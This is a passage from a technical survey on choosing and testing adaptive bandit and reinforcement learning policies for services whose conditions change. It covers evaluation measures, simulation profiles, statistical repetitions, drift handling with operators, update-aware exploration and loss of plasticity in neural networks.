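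To test changing conditions, Hosseini and colleagues let clients come and go while keeping the expected number at 20. With low turnover, a new client arrived about every 400 rounds and stayed for 8,000 on average, while with high turnover, one arrived every 100 rounds and stayed for 2,000. Average throughput again differed little. EXP3 had the highest fairness at all three levels of turnover and less variable throughput than Thompson sampling or BROAD. BROAD's fairness was only slightly above 0.5.

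These changes are mild. Even with high turnover, each arrival or departure changes the number of clients by about 5%, and the peers' capacities stay the same. The reported tests include no sudden failure of a fast peer or surge of new clients, so they show how the policies cope with gradual turnover but not how they recover from an abrupt context shift. Convergence inertia would also need a new definition here, because a client's best pair of peers depends on what the other clients are doing.

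The video results show why an operator may want a policy that doesn't switch too readily. Hosseini and colleagues simulated playback using the bandwidth that clients received under unequal capacities. On average, videos stalled for 27 per cent of the time with BROAD and 41 per cent with random choice. BROAD seldom changes peers, so its bandwidth is steady and the player can choose a suitable picture quality. But a client that settles on slow peers tends to stay with them, and BROAD had the worst result at the 95th percentile, where videos stalled for 55 per cent of the time.

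## Comparing candidate policies and choosing one

To choose a policy for a particular service, an engineer has to pick measures, build test contexts, run each candidate often enough to trust the averages, and decide what the ranking means for that service. Published experiments offer limited help. Gerostathopoulos, Vogel and colleagues reviewed the 2011 to 2020 papers from a leading conference on self-adaptive systems in *How do we Evaluate Self-adaptive Software Systems?* Of the 126 full papers, 82 included an experiment, and only 28 of those stated a research question or a hypothesis. Of the experiments' 165 objectives, 75 concerned effectiveness, 34 learning ability and 24 speed, and the other 32 covered robustness, scalability and everything else. Töpfer, Plášil and colleagues ran into several unexpected difficulties when they applied online learning to a smart-farming system in *Online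 ML Self-adaptation in Face of Traps* (2023), and they add that few papers report the limitations of such methods.

### What each measure shows and hides

Suppose a run has two contexts of 500 rounds each, and every round on the wrong arm loses 0.3. Policy A picks the wrong arm in the first 50 rounds and again in the 100 rounds after the shift, and otherwise errs 1 per cent of the time. Policy B picks the wrong arm in the first 60 rounds of each context and then errs 15 per cent of the time. Their expected losses are

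$$0.3\,(150 + 0.01 \times 850) \approx 48 \quad\text{for A}, \qquad 0.3\,(120 + 0.15 \times 880) \approx 76 \quad\text{for B}.$$

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | What the engineer has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic regret | 48 | 76 | Each arm's mean reward in every round |
| Share of rounds on the best arm | 84% | 75% | The best arm in each context |
| Recovery time | 100 rounds | 60 rounds | The best arm after the shift, and when the shift happened |
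| Loss in the 100 rounds after the shift | 30 | 20 | The mean rewards after the shift, and when it happened |
| Convergence inertia | Undefined | Undefined | The best arm in a context, and when two visits to it began |

Policy A has the lower regret, but nearly two-thirds of its loss comes in one unbroken stretch. If the service fails after 80 bad rounds in a row, only B is usable. Dynamic regret doesn't show this because it adds up losses regardless of when they occur. Calculating it also requires mean rewards, which nobody knows on a live service. An engineer who only wants to rank the policies can use total reward instead, if all the policies face the same conditions.

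Measuring the share of rounds in which a policy picks the best arm requires less knowledge but treats all errors alike. With 42 configurations, the second-best may be almost as good as the best, yet a policy that always picked the second-best would score zero.

Recovery time depends on what share of correct choices the engineer counts as recovery. B recovers after 60 rounds if the threshold is 80 per cent, but it never reaches 90 per cent because it still errs 15 per cent of the time. Some runs will end before the policy has recovered. Leaving these runs out of the average would make the worst policies look better than they are, so the engineer should report the number of such runs.

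For a fragile service, the most relevant measure is the loss just after a shift, and the engineer should look at its worst case over all shifts and runs as well as its average. The worst case tends to grow with the number of runs, so every candidate needs the same number of runs. Loss just after a shift leaves out B's steady losses in quiet periods.

Convergence inertia is undefined here because neither context returns. Suppose the first context does return, and each policy takes as long to recover as it did after the first shift. Over windows of 100 rounds, A scores about −0.50 and B scores 0. Over windows of 50 rounds, both score 0, because neither policy finds the best arm within 50 rounds on either visit. An engineer who used only the shorter window would see no difference between the policies.

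Without a limit on bad stretches, the better choice depends on how long contexts last. For a context of $m$ rounds that follows a shift, the expected number of wrong rounds is $99 + 0.01m$ for A and $51 + 0.15m$ for B. These are equal at about 343 rounds, so B also has the lower regret if shifts come more often than that. It is therefore sensible to set any hard limits first, discard the policies that break them, and compare regret among the rest.

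### When a good enough arm will do

Some operators need only an acceptable arm. If $\theta$ is the lowest acceptable mean reward, the satisficing regret is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\{0,\; \theta - \mu_t(a_t)\}.$$

An arm above the threshold costs nothing, however much better another arm may be. As noted earlier, the total loss can stay below a constant in a stationary problem, but not in general once conditions change. With $L \ge 1$ change points at unknown times, it must grow in the worst case at a rate of order

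$$\frac{L+1}{\Delta}\,\ln\frac{\Delta^2 T}{L+1},$$

where *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* considers two arms, one $\Delta$ above the threshold and one $\Delta$ below, that change places at each change point. For one change and $\Delta = 0.3$, this is about 41 for 10,000 rounds and 71 for a million, ignoring constants.

If the change times were known in advance, the policy could restart at each one and incur constant regret per stable period. Otherwise, it has to keep checking whether its current arm is still acceptable. Over a longer run, chance variation is more likely to cause a false alarm, so the policy needs stronger evidence before it drops an arm.

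The growth from a constant to $\ln T$ is slow, but a policy built for the stationary case may do much worse than that. One such policy tries every arm once, then picks the arm with the highest average if that average reaches the threshold, and otherwise picks at random. By the recovery rule, if the arm it is picking drops from 0.8 to 0.2 after 1,000 rounds, that arm's average takes another 1,000 rounds to fall below a threshold of 0.5. If the other arms' averages stay lower during that time, the policy keeps picking the unacceptable arm.

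The paper's own algorithm avoids this by looking at recent rewards:

1. While it has no preferred arm, it tries the arms in turn.
2. For each arm, it averages the latest 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rewards. If any of these averages exceeds the threshold by a safety margin, the arm becomes the preferred one.
3. It picks only that arm until one of its recent averages falls below the threshold by the margin, and then returns to step 1.

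The margin for an average of $w$ rewards is $\sqrt{2(4\ln T + \ln K)/w}$. With three arms and 10,000 rounds, the policy would drop the arm in the example after about 980 rounds, which is hardly better than 1,000. But this margin allows for noisier rewards than scores between 0 and 1 can produce. Half the margin is enough for such scores and cuts the delay to about 245 rounds. The delay also does not depend on how long the arm had worked well.

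A constant loss is still possible if one arm always stays above the threshold and no arm above it ever falls below it. An arm's improvement then does no harm, even under the policy that uses ordinary averages. An operator whose configurations can break can't rely on these conditions.

### Building the test contexts

Testing policies on a live service is slow. Ten candidate policies, each with 100 runs of 500 rounds at five seconds a round, would occupy the Emergent Web Server for 29 days. *MockSAS* (Alberts, Gerostathopoulos and Bureš, 2023) presents a Python package that replaces the system with a profile of its outputs. The engineer uses a small purpose-built language to specify how contexts, arms and rewards are related, and the policies then run on this profile. Measuring all 42 configurations 100 times in each of three contexts would take about 17.5 hours at five seconds a measurement.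 After that, thousands of runs take very little time.

Alberts and colleagues also compare results from a profile with results from the real system it replaces. An engineer repeating this check on another system needs to compare more than mean reward. If 20 rounds of a 240-round run follow a return, a profile that is wrong by 0.3 in each of those 20 would change the mean by only 0.025. The profile could therefore rank policies correctly by mean reward and still misrepresent how they recover. Comparing the arms chosen in the mock with those chosen in the real system just after each shift would reveal the error.

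Old logs can provide a first screening that uses fewer resources. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) uses records from fixed A/B tests, which compare options without adapting to the results, to estimate how candidate bandit policies would have ranked. It then runs the selected policies in a simulator with known reward probabilities. This can eliminate weak candidates before deployment, but the logs cover only the conditions that occurred during the original tests.

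A good ranking on one system may not carry over to another. *Search-Based Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2020), a survey of a neighbouring field, found that most studies tested on a single system, usually a simulator. An engineer's comparison should include at least the controller already in use, the best fixed arm and random choice among the candidates. In *Adapting with Regret*, Alberts compared bandit policies with solutions supplied by the test systems' creators and found that the policies could perform nearly as well. A policy that can't beat the current controller in the contexts that matter isn't worth deploying, even if it ranks above other bandits.

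### A profile from real hardware

NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library, chooses a method each time the processors in a computing cluster exchange data. It uses a cost model to predict the fastest method but never corrects the model with measured times. *NCCL-BOT* (Shteingart, Sapio and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate bandit for each combination of operation, cluster size and message size. Each bandit starts from the cost model's predictions and learns from the times it observes.

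They timed every available method 100 times in each context and replayed these measurements to the policies. They tuned the policies on clusters of 4 and 8 nodes (machines with eight processors each) and tested them almost entirely on clusters of 16 and 32. The table compares the cost model's choices with those of a version of UCB1 in the 154 test contexts. Losses are extra time relative to the best method.

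| | Cost model | UCB1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 6.1% | 1.6% |
| Loss at the 99th percentile of contexts | 103% | 9.9% |
| Contexts with a loss above 10% | 19 | 1 |

The cost model has a mean loss of 6 per cent, but it is exactly right in most contexts and badly wrong in a few. The bandit removes most of the large errors, but its exploration causes a median loss of about 1 per cent in contexts where the cost model was already right, so an operator who looked only at typical contexts would keep the cost model.

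The comparison also includes fixed selectors, trained once on the same measurements from the smaller clusters. They matched the bandit's mean loss, and there was only weak evidence that the bandit had fewer large losses. When the selectors had some measurements from the larger clusters, their mean loss was as low as the bandit's or lower. So if an engineer can measure the important contexts in advance, learning during operation may add little.

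Live tests were less favourable than the replay. The tuned UCB1 policy lost several times as much as it had offline, and for small messages the learning policies were slower than NCCL's standard selection. The replay leaves out the overhead of collecting measurements and keeping the processors' records in agreement, as well as a setup delay of 5.7 to 7.8 seconds the first time the system uses one of the methods. Shteingart and colleagues do not report a net gain for the whole system. A profile is useful for eliminating candidates, but the last two or three still need a trial on the real system.

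### Testing for conditions outside the profile

A profile can't contain an unforeseen context, because someone has to name a context before measuring the arms in it. An engineer could invent rewards for "something unexpected", but the results would then depend on those invented rewards. The engineer can still test whether a policy relies too heavily on the particular contexts, shift times and shift sizes used to tune it.

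**Held-out contexts.** The engineer sets some contexts aside, tunes every policy on the others, and runs the final comparison on those set aside. Tuning on small clusters and testing on large ones, as in the NCCL tests, is harder than holding out contexts at random, because the test contexts differ systematically from the tuning contexts. For the web service, the engineer could tune on light and moderate traffic and test on a surge. Daniëls and Goethals, in *Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits for News Recommendations*, tuned each policy on 15 simulated runs and reported results from 100 new ones. Every run had different articles with different popularity patterns, so a setting that happened to suit the first 15 runs had no special advantage in the next 100.

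**Random shift times.** In the two-context example, a policy that restarted every 500 rounds would discard its old data exactly when the conditions changed. If the shift could come anywhere in the restart cycle, the old data would remain for an average of 250 rounds after the shift. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* avoids such coincidences by giving every round the same small probability of a change, so the time since the last change doesn't help predict the next one.

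**Shifts of graded size.** The most damaging shift may be neither the smallest nor the largest. Suppose a policy needs $10/g^2$ rounds to notice that its arm is now worse than another by $g$, which is of the same order as the earlier figure of 92 rewards for a GLR test and a shift of 0.3. If the context lasts 500 rounds, the loss is

$$g \times \min\{500,\; 10/g^2\}.$$

The policy doesn't notice a shift of 0.05 and loses 25. With a shift of 0.5, it loses 20 because it notices the change after 40 rounds. With a shift of 0.14, it loses about 70. Testing only a tiny shift and a large one would miss the worst case, so the engineer should try at least five or six sizes and plot the loss against size. The tests also need shifts in both directions, since a surge that overloads the service differs from a lull that leaves servers idle.

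### Running enough repetitions

The number of runs varies widely between studies. Gerogiannis and colleagues averaged results over 4,000 runs for each horizon in their simulations, Alberts and Gerostathopoulos used 30 runs on SWIM, and *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* used 15.

Fifteen runs per policy may not be enough to detect even a large difference. Policies A and B differ by 28 in expected loss. If each policy's loss varied between runs with a standard deviation of 40, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference would be about 30 with 15 runs each and about 11 with 100 runs each.

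The engineer can compare policies more precisely with the same number of runs by giving every policy the same contexts, shift times and rewards. A difficult shift then affects all the policies in that run, so much of the variation cancels when their losses are subtracted. If the two policies' losses had a correlation of 0.8, the margin with 15 paired runs would fall from 30 to 14. This is easy to do on a profile but impossible on real servers because, as Moreno and colleagues point out, nobody can reproduce the conditions exactly.

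Measures based on few rounds need more runs. For a policy that picks among three arms at random, inertia over windows of 20 rounds has a standard deviation of 0.15 in a single run, so an average over 30 runs has a margin of error of about 0.05. Reducing the margin to 0.02 takes about 210 runs.

Research on reinforcement learning, the wider field of trial-and-error learning that includes bandits, gives further reasons for caution. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calculated several kinds of confidence interval from 10 runs, and four of them missed the mean estimated from 250 runs. *Position* (2024) found that bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by repeatedly resampling the observed runs, failed too often with few runs, and that reliable intervals would need at least 20 to 50 times as much computing. That much computing is a serious obstacle when every run trains a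 large neural network, but much less so for a bandit on a profile.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found substantial uncertainty in median scores even with 50 runs, and much less in the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results. The interquartile mean may summarize typical performance well, but relying on it is risky for an operator worried about rare failures. If a policy collapsed in one run out of five, the interquartile mean would leave out every collapse.

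Rare failures need to be counted separately. If none of 30 independent runs fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. After 300 runs without a failure, the limit falls to 1 per cent. *Testing Self Adaptive Software with Probabilistic Guarantees on Performance Metrics* demonstrates the same trade-off between the amount of test data and confidence, using a tele-assistance service. These limits apply only to conditions drawn in the same way as the test conditions.

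### Reading the ranking

More runs in the same contexts do not make up for having few contexts. The NCCL study's 154 test contexts came from nine combinations of operation and cluster size, and neighbouring message sizes gave similar results, so Shteingart and colleagues based their main test on the nine combinations. A sign-flip test assumes that if two policies were equally good, each combination would be equally likely to favour either, and calculates how often chance alone would produce differences as large as those observed.

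Six of the nine combinations involved the larger clusters. Even if all six favour one policy, the probability of such a result by chance is $2/2^6$, or about 3 per cent. Repeating the runs cannot reduce this probability, and correcting for multiple comparisons raised it to 12.5 per cent. An engineer who tests policies in two contexts can learn precisely how they behave in those two, but very little about how they would behave in a third.

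*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) likewise recommends testing the differences between pairs of algorithms and calculating confidence intervals for their ranks. If two policies are too close to separate, the engineer can choose the one that is easier to understand and monitor. Shteingart and colleagues did this when three policies performed almost equally in tuning. They featured UCB1 because its choices involve no randomness, so every processor can calculate the same choice from the same records.

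The ranking of policies can also change with the amount of data. In the news simulations, Daniëls and Goethals compared each policy's clicks with those of a policy given every article's true appeal. An ordinary sliding window keeps the latest recommendations across all articles, while a per-article window keeps the latest ones for each article.

| Version of UCB | 1 recommendation per second | 10 recommendations per second |
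|---|---|---|
| Ordinary averages | 58% | 82% |
| Sliding window | 60% | 63% |
| Discounting | 50% | 54% |
| Separate window for each article | 66% | 87% |

The ordinary window performed slightly better than no window with little traffic but far worse with ten times as much, so a large site relying on a small site's results would have chosen the worse policy.

### Choosing by the conditions expected

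The news results also show why an engineer should consider what kind of change to expect before considering how much. Articles usually lose appeal as they age, so one that has done badly is seldom worth another try. Discounting and ordinary windows discard the bad results, so the policy keeps retrying the article. With a separate window for each article, the policy discards an article's old results only when it recommends that article again. It can therefore detect when a popular article fades without retrying unpopular ones. Failing to retry would be a serious weakness for a service whose neglected configurations may improve.

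The choice of policy depends partly on how long each context lasts relative to the time a policy needs to learn it. If a policy needs 60 rounds and contexts last 40, it will usually be acting on outdated evidence, and a fixed arm that does tolerably in every context is likely to be the better choice. When contexts last a few hundred rounds, discounting or a sliding window is a reasonable first candidate, with the amount of forgetting set by the expected number of changes. When abrupt shifts are thousands of rounds apart, a stationary policy with a change detector has time both to detect a shift and to benefit from restarting. UCB1 without a detector is also worth comparing, because it often finds an improved arm quickly by itself. For slow drift, gradual forgetting is the safer start, because the change at any one moment is small and hard to detect.

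The choice of policy also depends on how large the shifts can be. If the operator can tolerate the largest likely loss, a policy that seeks a good enough arm avoids much needless exploration. A reliable limit on the total change also helps. Xiaojin Zhang shows that, if rewards are noise-free and the total variation over the run is at most $V$, a policy can try every arm once and permanently drop any arm more than $2V$ behind the best. The best arm can fall by at most $V$ and the other can rise by at most $V$, so the dropped arm can never take the lead. With $V = 0.1$, a web server might be able to drop 37 of its 42 configurations and monitor only the five within 0.2 of the best. If the limit is wrong, the policy may drop an arm that later becomes the best, so an operator who is guessing at $V$ should keep checking all the arms.

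Forced exploration in 5 per cent of rounds, on arms whose reward is 0.3 lower than that of the arm in use, loses 150 in reward over 10,000 rounds. Finding one neglected arm that has become 0.3 better than the arm in use recovers this loss if the improvement lasts another 500 rounds. If such improvements are much rarer than once in 10,000 rounds, the engineer should explore less and rely on an alarm that monitors the arm in use. This calculation doesn't apply when a single trial of an arm can cause an outage. The engineer should exclude such an arm from random exploration and test it on a copy of the system first.

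The choice of policy depends partly on **whether old contexts return**. If the policy can observe the context, it can keep a separate record for each one and resume where it left off when that context returns. This works well when there are few contexts and they recur often. For example, in one log of a language model's training, 719 data exchanges fell into only nine contexts, so each came up about 80 times on average. With hundreds of contexts that each occur only a few times, each record would hold too little data, and the policy would need features that let it share what it learns across contexts.

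A policy that can't observe the context and forgets old data must relearn each context when it returns. The engineer should then test the policy on a sequence that leaves a context and comes back to it, and measure convergence inertia along with the loss just after each shift. If relearning causes most of the loss, it may help to store the old estimates and try them again after an alarm. A false match would start the policy on the wrong arm, so the stored estimates should carry little weight until new rewards support them.

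## When actions or system states change too

In the bandit model, the list of arms is fixed and one choice has no effect on the rewards available in the next round. Both assumptions can fail after deployment. An update may add configurations that the policy has never tried. A server that was overloaded a minute ago may still be clearing its backlog, so even the right choice scores badly now.

### Outcomes that no longer fit the goals

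DeltaIoT, on a university campus in Leuven, Belgium, is a network of 16 battery-powered sensors that relay messages by radio to a gateway. Researchers test self-adaptive software on a simulated version. Four sensors have two outgoing links each, and the controller can divide each one's messages between its links in six ways, which gives $6^4 = 1{,}296$ configurations. Trying each configuration for one ten-minute cycle would take nine days. The controller therefore uses a model of the network to estimate a configuration's packet loss (the share of messages that never arrive) and energy use before applying it.

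In *Dealing with Drift of Adaptation Spaces in Learning-based Self-Adaptive Systems*, Gheibi and Weyns (2024) express the goals for this network as a ranking instead of a single score. An operator marks classes of similar outcomes on a chart of packet loss against energy use and ranks the classes. In each cycle, the controller checks configurations in random order until it finds one in the best class available.

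The list of configurations stays the same, but their outcomes drift. For example, construction work near some of the links might add so much interference that the outcomes of most configurations fall outside every known class. The controller then has no ranking for them. After more than ten misfits, it assigns each configuration to the most likely known class, even if the fit is poor. In one test, a drift like this began at cycle 250, and average packet loss rose to 38 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for an ideal classifier that knew all the classes in advance.

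Lifelong self-adaptation, the remedy that Gheibi and Weyns propose, adds a slower learning loop above the controller:

1. Every ten cycles, the loop collects the estimated outcomes from those cycles.
2. It counts the outcomes that lie more than about three standard deviations from every known class. If they make up less than 20 per cent of the total, it does nothing.
3. Otherwise it treats the misfits as a new learning task, and fits between one and five new classes to them.
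4. The operator sees the new classes on the chart, redraws them if necessary, and ranks them together with the old ones.
5. The controller carries on with the enlarged model and the new ranking.

With this loop and an operator, packet loss after the drift was again 18 per cent. Utility, weighted 0.8 for packet loss and 0.2 for energy use, was 0.80, compared with 0.58 without the operator and 0.81 for the ideal classifier. Gheibi and Weyns then varied the order in which classes appeared and whether packet loss or energy use had the greater weight. Across all scenarios, average utility was 0.79 with the operator and 0.68 without. The gain came from three of the six orders, because in the other three the old classes still worked well enough.

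They conclude that the operator is essential, but their design makes this result nearly certain. A new class without a rank never enters the controller's goals, so detecting it has no effect on its own. The "operator" in these tests was a program that applied preset preferences whenever the loop called it. A human operator who slept for eight hours would leave the network at 38 per cent packet loss for 48 cycles.

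Whether a person has to intervene depends on what has changed. In earlier work that Gheibi and Weyns summarize, machinery periodically disturbed the radio links, and the loop retrained the controller's predictions without human help because everyone still agreed on which outcomes were good. At a gas delivery station whose sensors drifted, someone had to run chemical tests to label some of the new data.

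A bandit with a numerical reward can always rank outcomes, because its formula gives every outcome a score. But it wouldn't alert anyone that the outcomes had moved to a region nobody had considered when writing the formula. An operator can add the second step of the loop to a bandit by raising an alarm when the measurements behind the reward leave their usual range.

### Options that arrive with an update

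An update can also change the list of configurations. Epsilon-greedy treats a new configuration as just one more option to try at random. In *Feature Model-Guided Online Reinforcement Learning for Self-Adaptive Services*, Metzger, Quinton and colleagues (2020) start $\varepsilon$ at 1 and reduce it by 3 per cent per round. By round 250, a policy like this explores in about one round in 2,000, so it would hardly ever try a configuration added by a later update unless the update also restarted exploration.

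Their remedy is to compare the software's feature model before and after the update. A feature model is a tree of the software's features, with rules about which can run together. In one example, a web application has three levels of data logging, an optional search function and an optional recommender that needs at least the medium level. With one logging level active at a time, this allows 13 combinations. If an update adds a more efficient logging level that doesn't support the recommender, three new combinations become possible. A policy that explores all 16 at random picks a new one less than a fifth of the time, whereas the guided policy explores the new ones first. It also deletes its estimates for combinations the update removed.

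A policy can also follow the tree when exploring between updates, for example by trying all the alternatives under one branch before moving to another. *Feature-Model-Guided Online Learning for Self-Adaptive Systems* reports tests on four systems, in which a policy explored until it found a combination that met a randomly chosen target. Following the tree reduced the number of combinations it explored by at most 19 per cent, and by about 1 per cent or less when the tree had only one or two levels. Knowing what the updates had changed helped much more, reducing the number by 39 to 92 per cent.

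The later experiments ran Q-learning, a method explained below, on CloudRM, a program that assigns computing tasks to machines in a data centre. Each choice ran for an hour. After an update, epsilon-greedy took an average of 75 hours to reach a set level of reward, but only 35 when it explored the new options first. Across all the policies tested, exploring new options first cut virtual machine starts and moves by 24 per cent, with almost no effect on energy use. Choosing randomly among the new options worked as well as the policies that also followed the tree, so an operator without a detailed feature model can get most of the benefit from a list of what is new.

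UCB1 already does something similar, because it tries every untried arm before using its index. But the largest CloudRM update added 216 arms. At an hour each, UCB1 would take nine days to try them all before returning to any arm that had already performed well.

Exploring new options first makes sense only if they are often better than the old ones. All the tested updates added options and removed none, which suits the method. The 2019 version postpones features that have only appeared in unsuccessful combinations. This led to wrong choices in a few updates, where such a feature became useful together with a new one. The method also can't detect an update that rewrites a feature but leaves the tree unchanged, so it keeps its estimates from the old software. A release is one of the few change points whose date an operator knows in advance, so it makes sense to give the affected arms' old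 rewards less weight from that date, whether or not the list of options has changed.

### When one action affects the next

A Markov decision process extends the bandit model with a state, such as the length of a server's backlog. In each round, the policy observes the state $s$ and picks an action $a$. It receives a reward $r$, and the system moves to a new state $s'$ with a probability that depends on $s$ and $a$. The aim is to maximize the sum of all future rewards, with a reward $k$ rounds away multiplied by $\gamma^k$. (This $\gamma$ discounts the future, whereas the one in Discounted UCB discounts the past.)

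Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method for such processes, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each round, it updates the estimate by

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

This is the constant-step-size rule from the bandit policies, except that the target also includes the policy's own estimate for the next state. If that estimate is out of date, the error passes to every state that leads to that state.

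Suppose a controller can rebuild a cache, which takes five one-minute steps and earns nothing until the end, when it earns 1. Leaving the cache alone for those five minutes earns 0.5. The controller has learned to rebuild. Then the traffic changes and a rebuilt cache earns 0. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and no discounting of the future, the first failed rebuild corrects only the estimate for the last step, from 1 to 0.9. The second rebuild passes a little of that correction to the step before, and so on. After $k$ rebuilds, the estimate for starting one is

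$$\sum_{i=0}^{4} \binom{k}{i}\, 0.1^i\, 0.9^{k-i},$$

which first drops below 0.5 at $k = 47$. A bandit policy that treated the whole rebuild as one arm, with the same step size, would switch after seven. The controller therefore wastes nearly four hours instead of 35 minutes, and loses 23.5 in reward instead of 3.5.

An improvement can take far longer to find. Suppose rebuilding used to be worthless, and the controller has learned to abandon it at any of the five steps and take the 0.5 instead. With two actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, epsilon-greedy continues with probability 0.05 at each step, so it completes a rebuild by chance about once in 3.2 million attempts. A bandit that treated the whole rebuild as a single arm would try it about once in 20 choices.

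If an action's effects last a few minutes, it may be better to keep the bandit and lengthen the round until it contains them. This leaves fewer rounds per day and no chance to change the action partway through a round. Where effects last too long for this, recovery takes longer than bandit results suggest. The CloudRM experiments don't show how much longer, because they used a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.2$. A reward four rounds away then counts for only 0.0016 of its value, which makes the problem almost a bandit problem. MASTER also covers reinforcement learning, but its alarm thresholds are still out of reach in practice.

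### Networks that stop learning

A table of estimates soon becomes impractical. Ten measurements with ten levels each make ten billion states, most of which a service will never visit. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which can estimate the value of an unfamiliar state from similar ones. But the network adds another reason for slow recovery, known as loss of plasticity. After training for a long time, it may learn new tasks ever more slowly, or hardly at all, whereas a table always responds to new rewards at the same rate.

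In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this loss by training a network on a long series of image tasks, each of which involved telling two kinds of object apart. The tasks didn't get harder, but the network went from classifying up to 88 per cent of test images correctly on early tasks to doing about as well as a simple linear model, or worse, by the 2,000th. They then trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and changed the friction of the floor every two million steps. The standard learning method, PPO, did well until the first change and worse after each one.

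The robot also failed when the friction never changed. Its performance improved for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing in every episode. Most of the network's units had become inactive. The robot's own behaviour changes the data it learns from, so the collapse did not require any change in the outside world.

Dohare and colleagues kept networks plastic with continual backpropagation, which resets a tiny proportion of the least-used units to random values at each step. They argue that networks need this kind of randomness to stay plastic. But a simple penalty on large weights also kept the image network improving for at least 5,000 tasks, so the case for randomness is weaker there than in the robot experiments.

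Later papers disagree about the cause. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists inactive units, growing weights and a shrinking variety of internal features, which don't always occur together. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) proposes a common mechanism in the curvature of the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. As the curvature disappears in most directions, gradient descent has few useful ways left to change the network. The paper reports that remedies designed for seemingly different problems all prevent this collapse. This suggests that the collapse is the common cause, but a remedy could restore both the curvature and the learning without one causing the other. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) derives two mechanisms and designs a remedy for one, the fading of the gradients that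 drive learning. *AltNet* (2025) says the precise cause is unknown.

Training too hard at the start can also do lasting damage. The economics survey describes an experiment in which 100 initial steps of excessive updates harmed an agent for hundreds of thousands of later steps. This matters for slow services because an engineer with little data will be tempted to train on it many times over. Gradual loss of plasticity may seem remote in such services, since at one decision a minute the robot's first two million steps would take almost four years.

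Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, measure plasticity directly. They take the network's current outputs, add random offsets, and train a copy to match the result for a fixed number of steps. If $L_0$ is the error before this training and $L_1$ the error after it, plasticity is

$$\frac{L_0 - L_1}{L_0}.$$

A network that cuts the error from 0.5 to 0.1 scores 0.8, and one that can't learn the offsets at all scores 0.

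Agents trained on three simulated walking and running tasks for a million steps each, with different amounts of sensor noise. Resetting all the networks every 200,000 steps improved results on the two harder tasks, and its relative advantage grew with the noise. It did not help on the easiest task. Adding layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, made resets less effective at all three levels of sensor noise but more effective when the noise was in the actions. These comparisons are based on five runs per setting.

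Restarting a bandit policy discards its old rewards, whereas these network resets discard what the network has learned but keep the stored experience for the new network to train on. A reset helps if the network has lost its ability to learn. After a context shift, though, much of the stored experience describes the old context, and the new network will relearn what applied there. An operator may need to discard or down-weight old data too.

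Instability can be a bigger problem than lost plasticity. Bordne and Biedenkapp found that value estimates became unstable in the hardest noisy tasks. Each estimate helps set the targets for others, as in Q-learning, so errors can compound until the values grow without limit. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) likewise attributes most of the decline under smooth, continuous change to instability. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that networks can stay plastic when conditions change gradually, and notes that most earlier tests switched tasks abruptly. A service whose traffic drifts over months may therefore be at less risk of losing plasticity than the robot on its changing floor.

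Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, found that the amount of random variation in PPO's actions significantly affects how much plasticity the network loses, a side effect that exploration doesn't have in a bandit. An engineer who adjusts exploration to catch shifts sooner should also check how the change affects the network over a long run.

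### Traps in a smart-farming system

Töpfer and colleagues simulated a smart-farming system in which actions also have lasting effects. Drones hover over a field to scare birds away from the crops, and share a charger with too few places. If a drone joins the queue early, it leaves part of the field unprotected, but if it waits too long, it may run out of battery. A neural network predicted how long each drone would have to wait for the charger, and the controller used this to decide when the drone should queue.

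Töpfer and colleagues found that always predicting a wait of about 35 steps worked as well as the network. The network had looked useful when they compared it with only two fixed guesses, 0 steps, which they expected to protect the crops best, and 100 steps, which they expected to save the most drones. Its results were close to the better guess on each measure. They recommend giving the simple alternative a parameter and tuning it as carefully as the learner. For a bandit, the equivalent baseline is the best fixed arm.

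A related mistake is to judge a learner by its prediction error. Waiting time was only one of many influences on the drones' survival, so predicting it better did little for the system. A learner can also score well while predicting the wrong quantity. Another network was supposed to predict a drone's battery level on arrival at the charger, but its training data included drones that had charged in the meantime. Removing those records made the predictions much better. A formula based on the known rate of energy use in flight did about as well without any training.

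A policy tuned to forget old data quickly can sustain an oscillation that it caused itself. In a drone-charging simulation, when the network predicted short waits, drones arrived with nearly empty batteries and took longer to charge, so the waits became long. The network then learned to predict long waits, so drones came early, charged quickly, and made the waits short again. Training on data from several past rounds of simulation, instead of only the latest, prevented the cycle. Discounting old data, the usual advice for context shifts, helps when the change is independent of the policy, but it can keep the oscillation going when the policy's own choices drive the change. An engineer can check for this by holding the policy's choices fixed for a while. If the swings stop, the policy was probably causing them.

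Learning did help when it was used to predict bird attacks, which followed a daily pattern that the drones couldn't influence. With a forecast, the controller could charge drones before a peak, and birds damaged 25.6 per cent of the crops, compared with 34.7 per cent under the best tuned rule without a forecast. Töpfer and colleagues used a simple nearest-neighbour method for the forecast because the neural network they tried first had failed to learn the pattern.

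### Measuring recovery when effects are delayed

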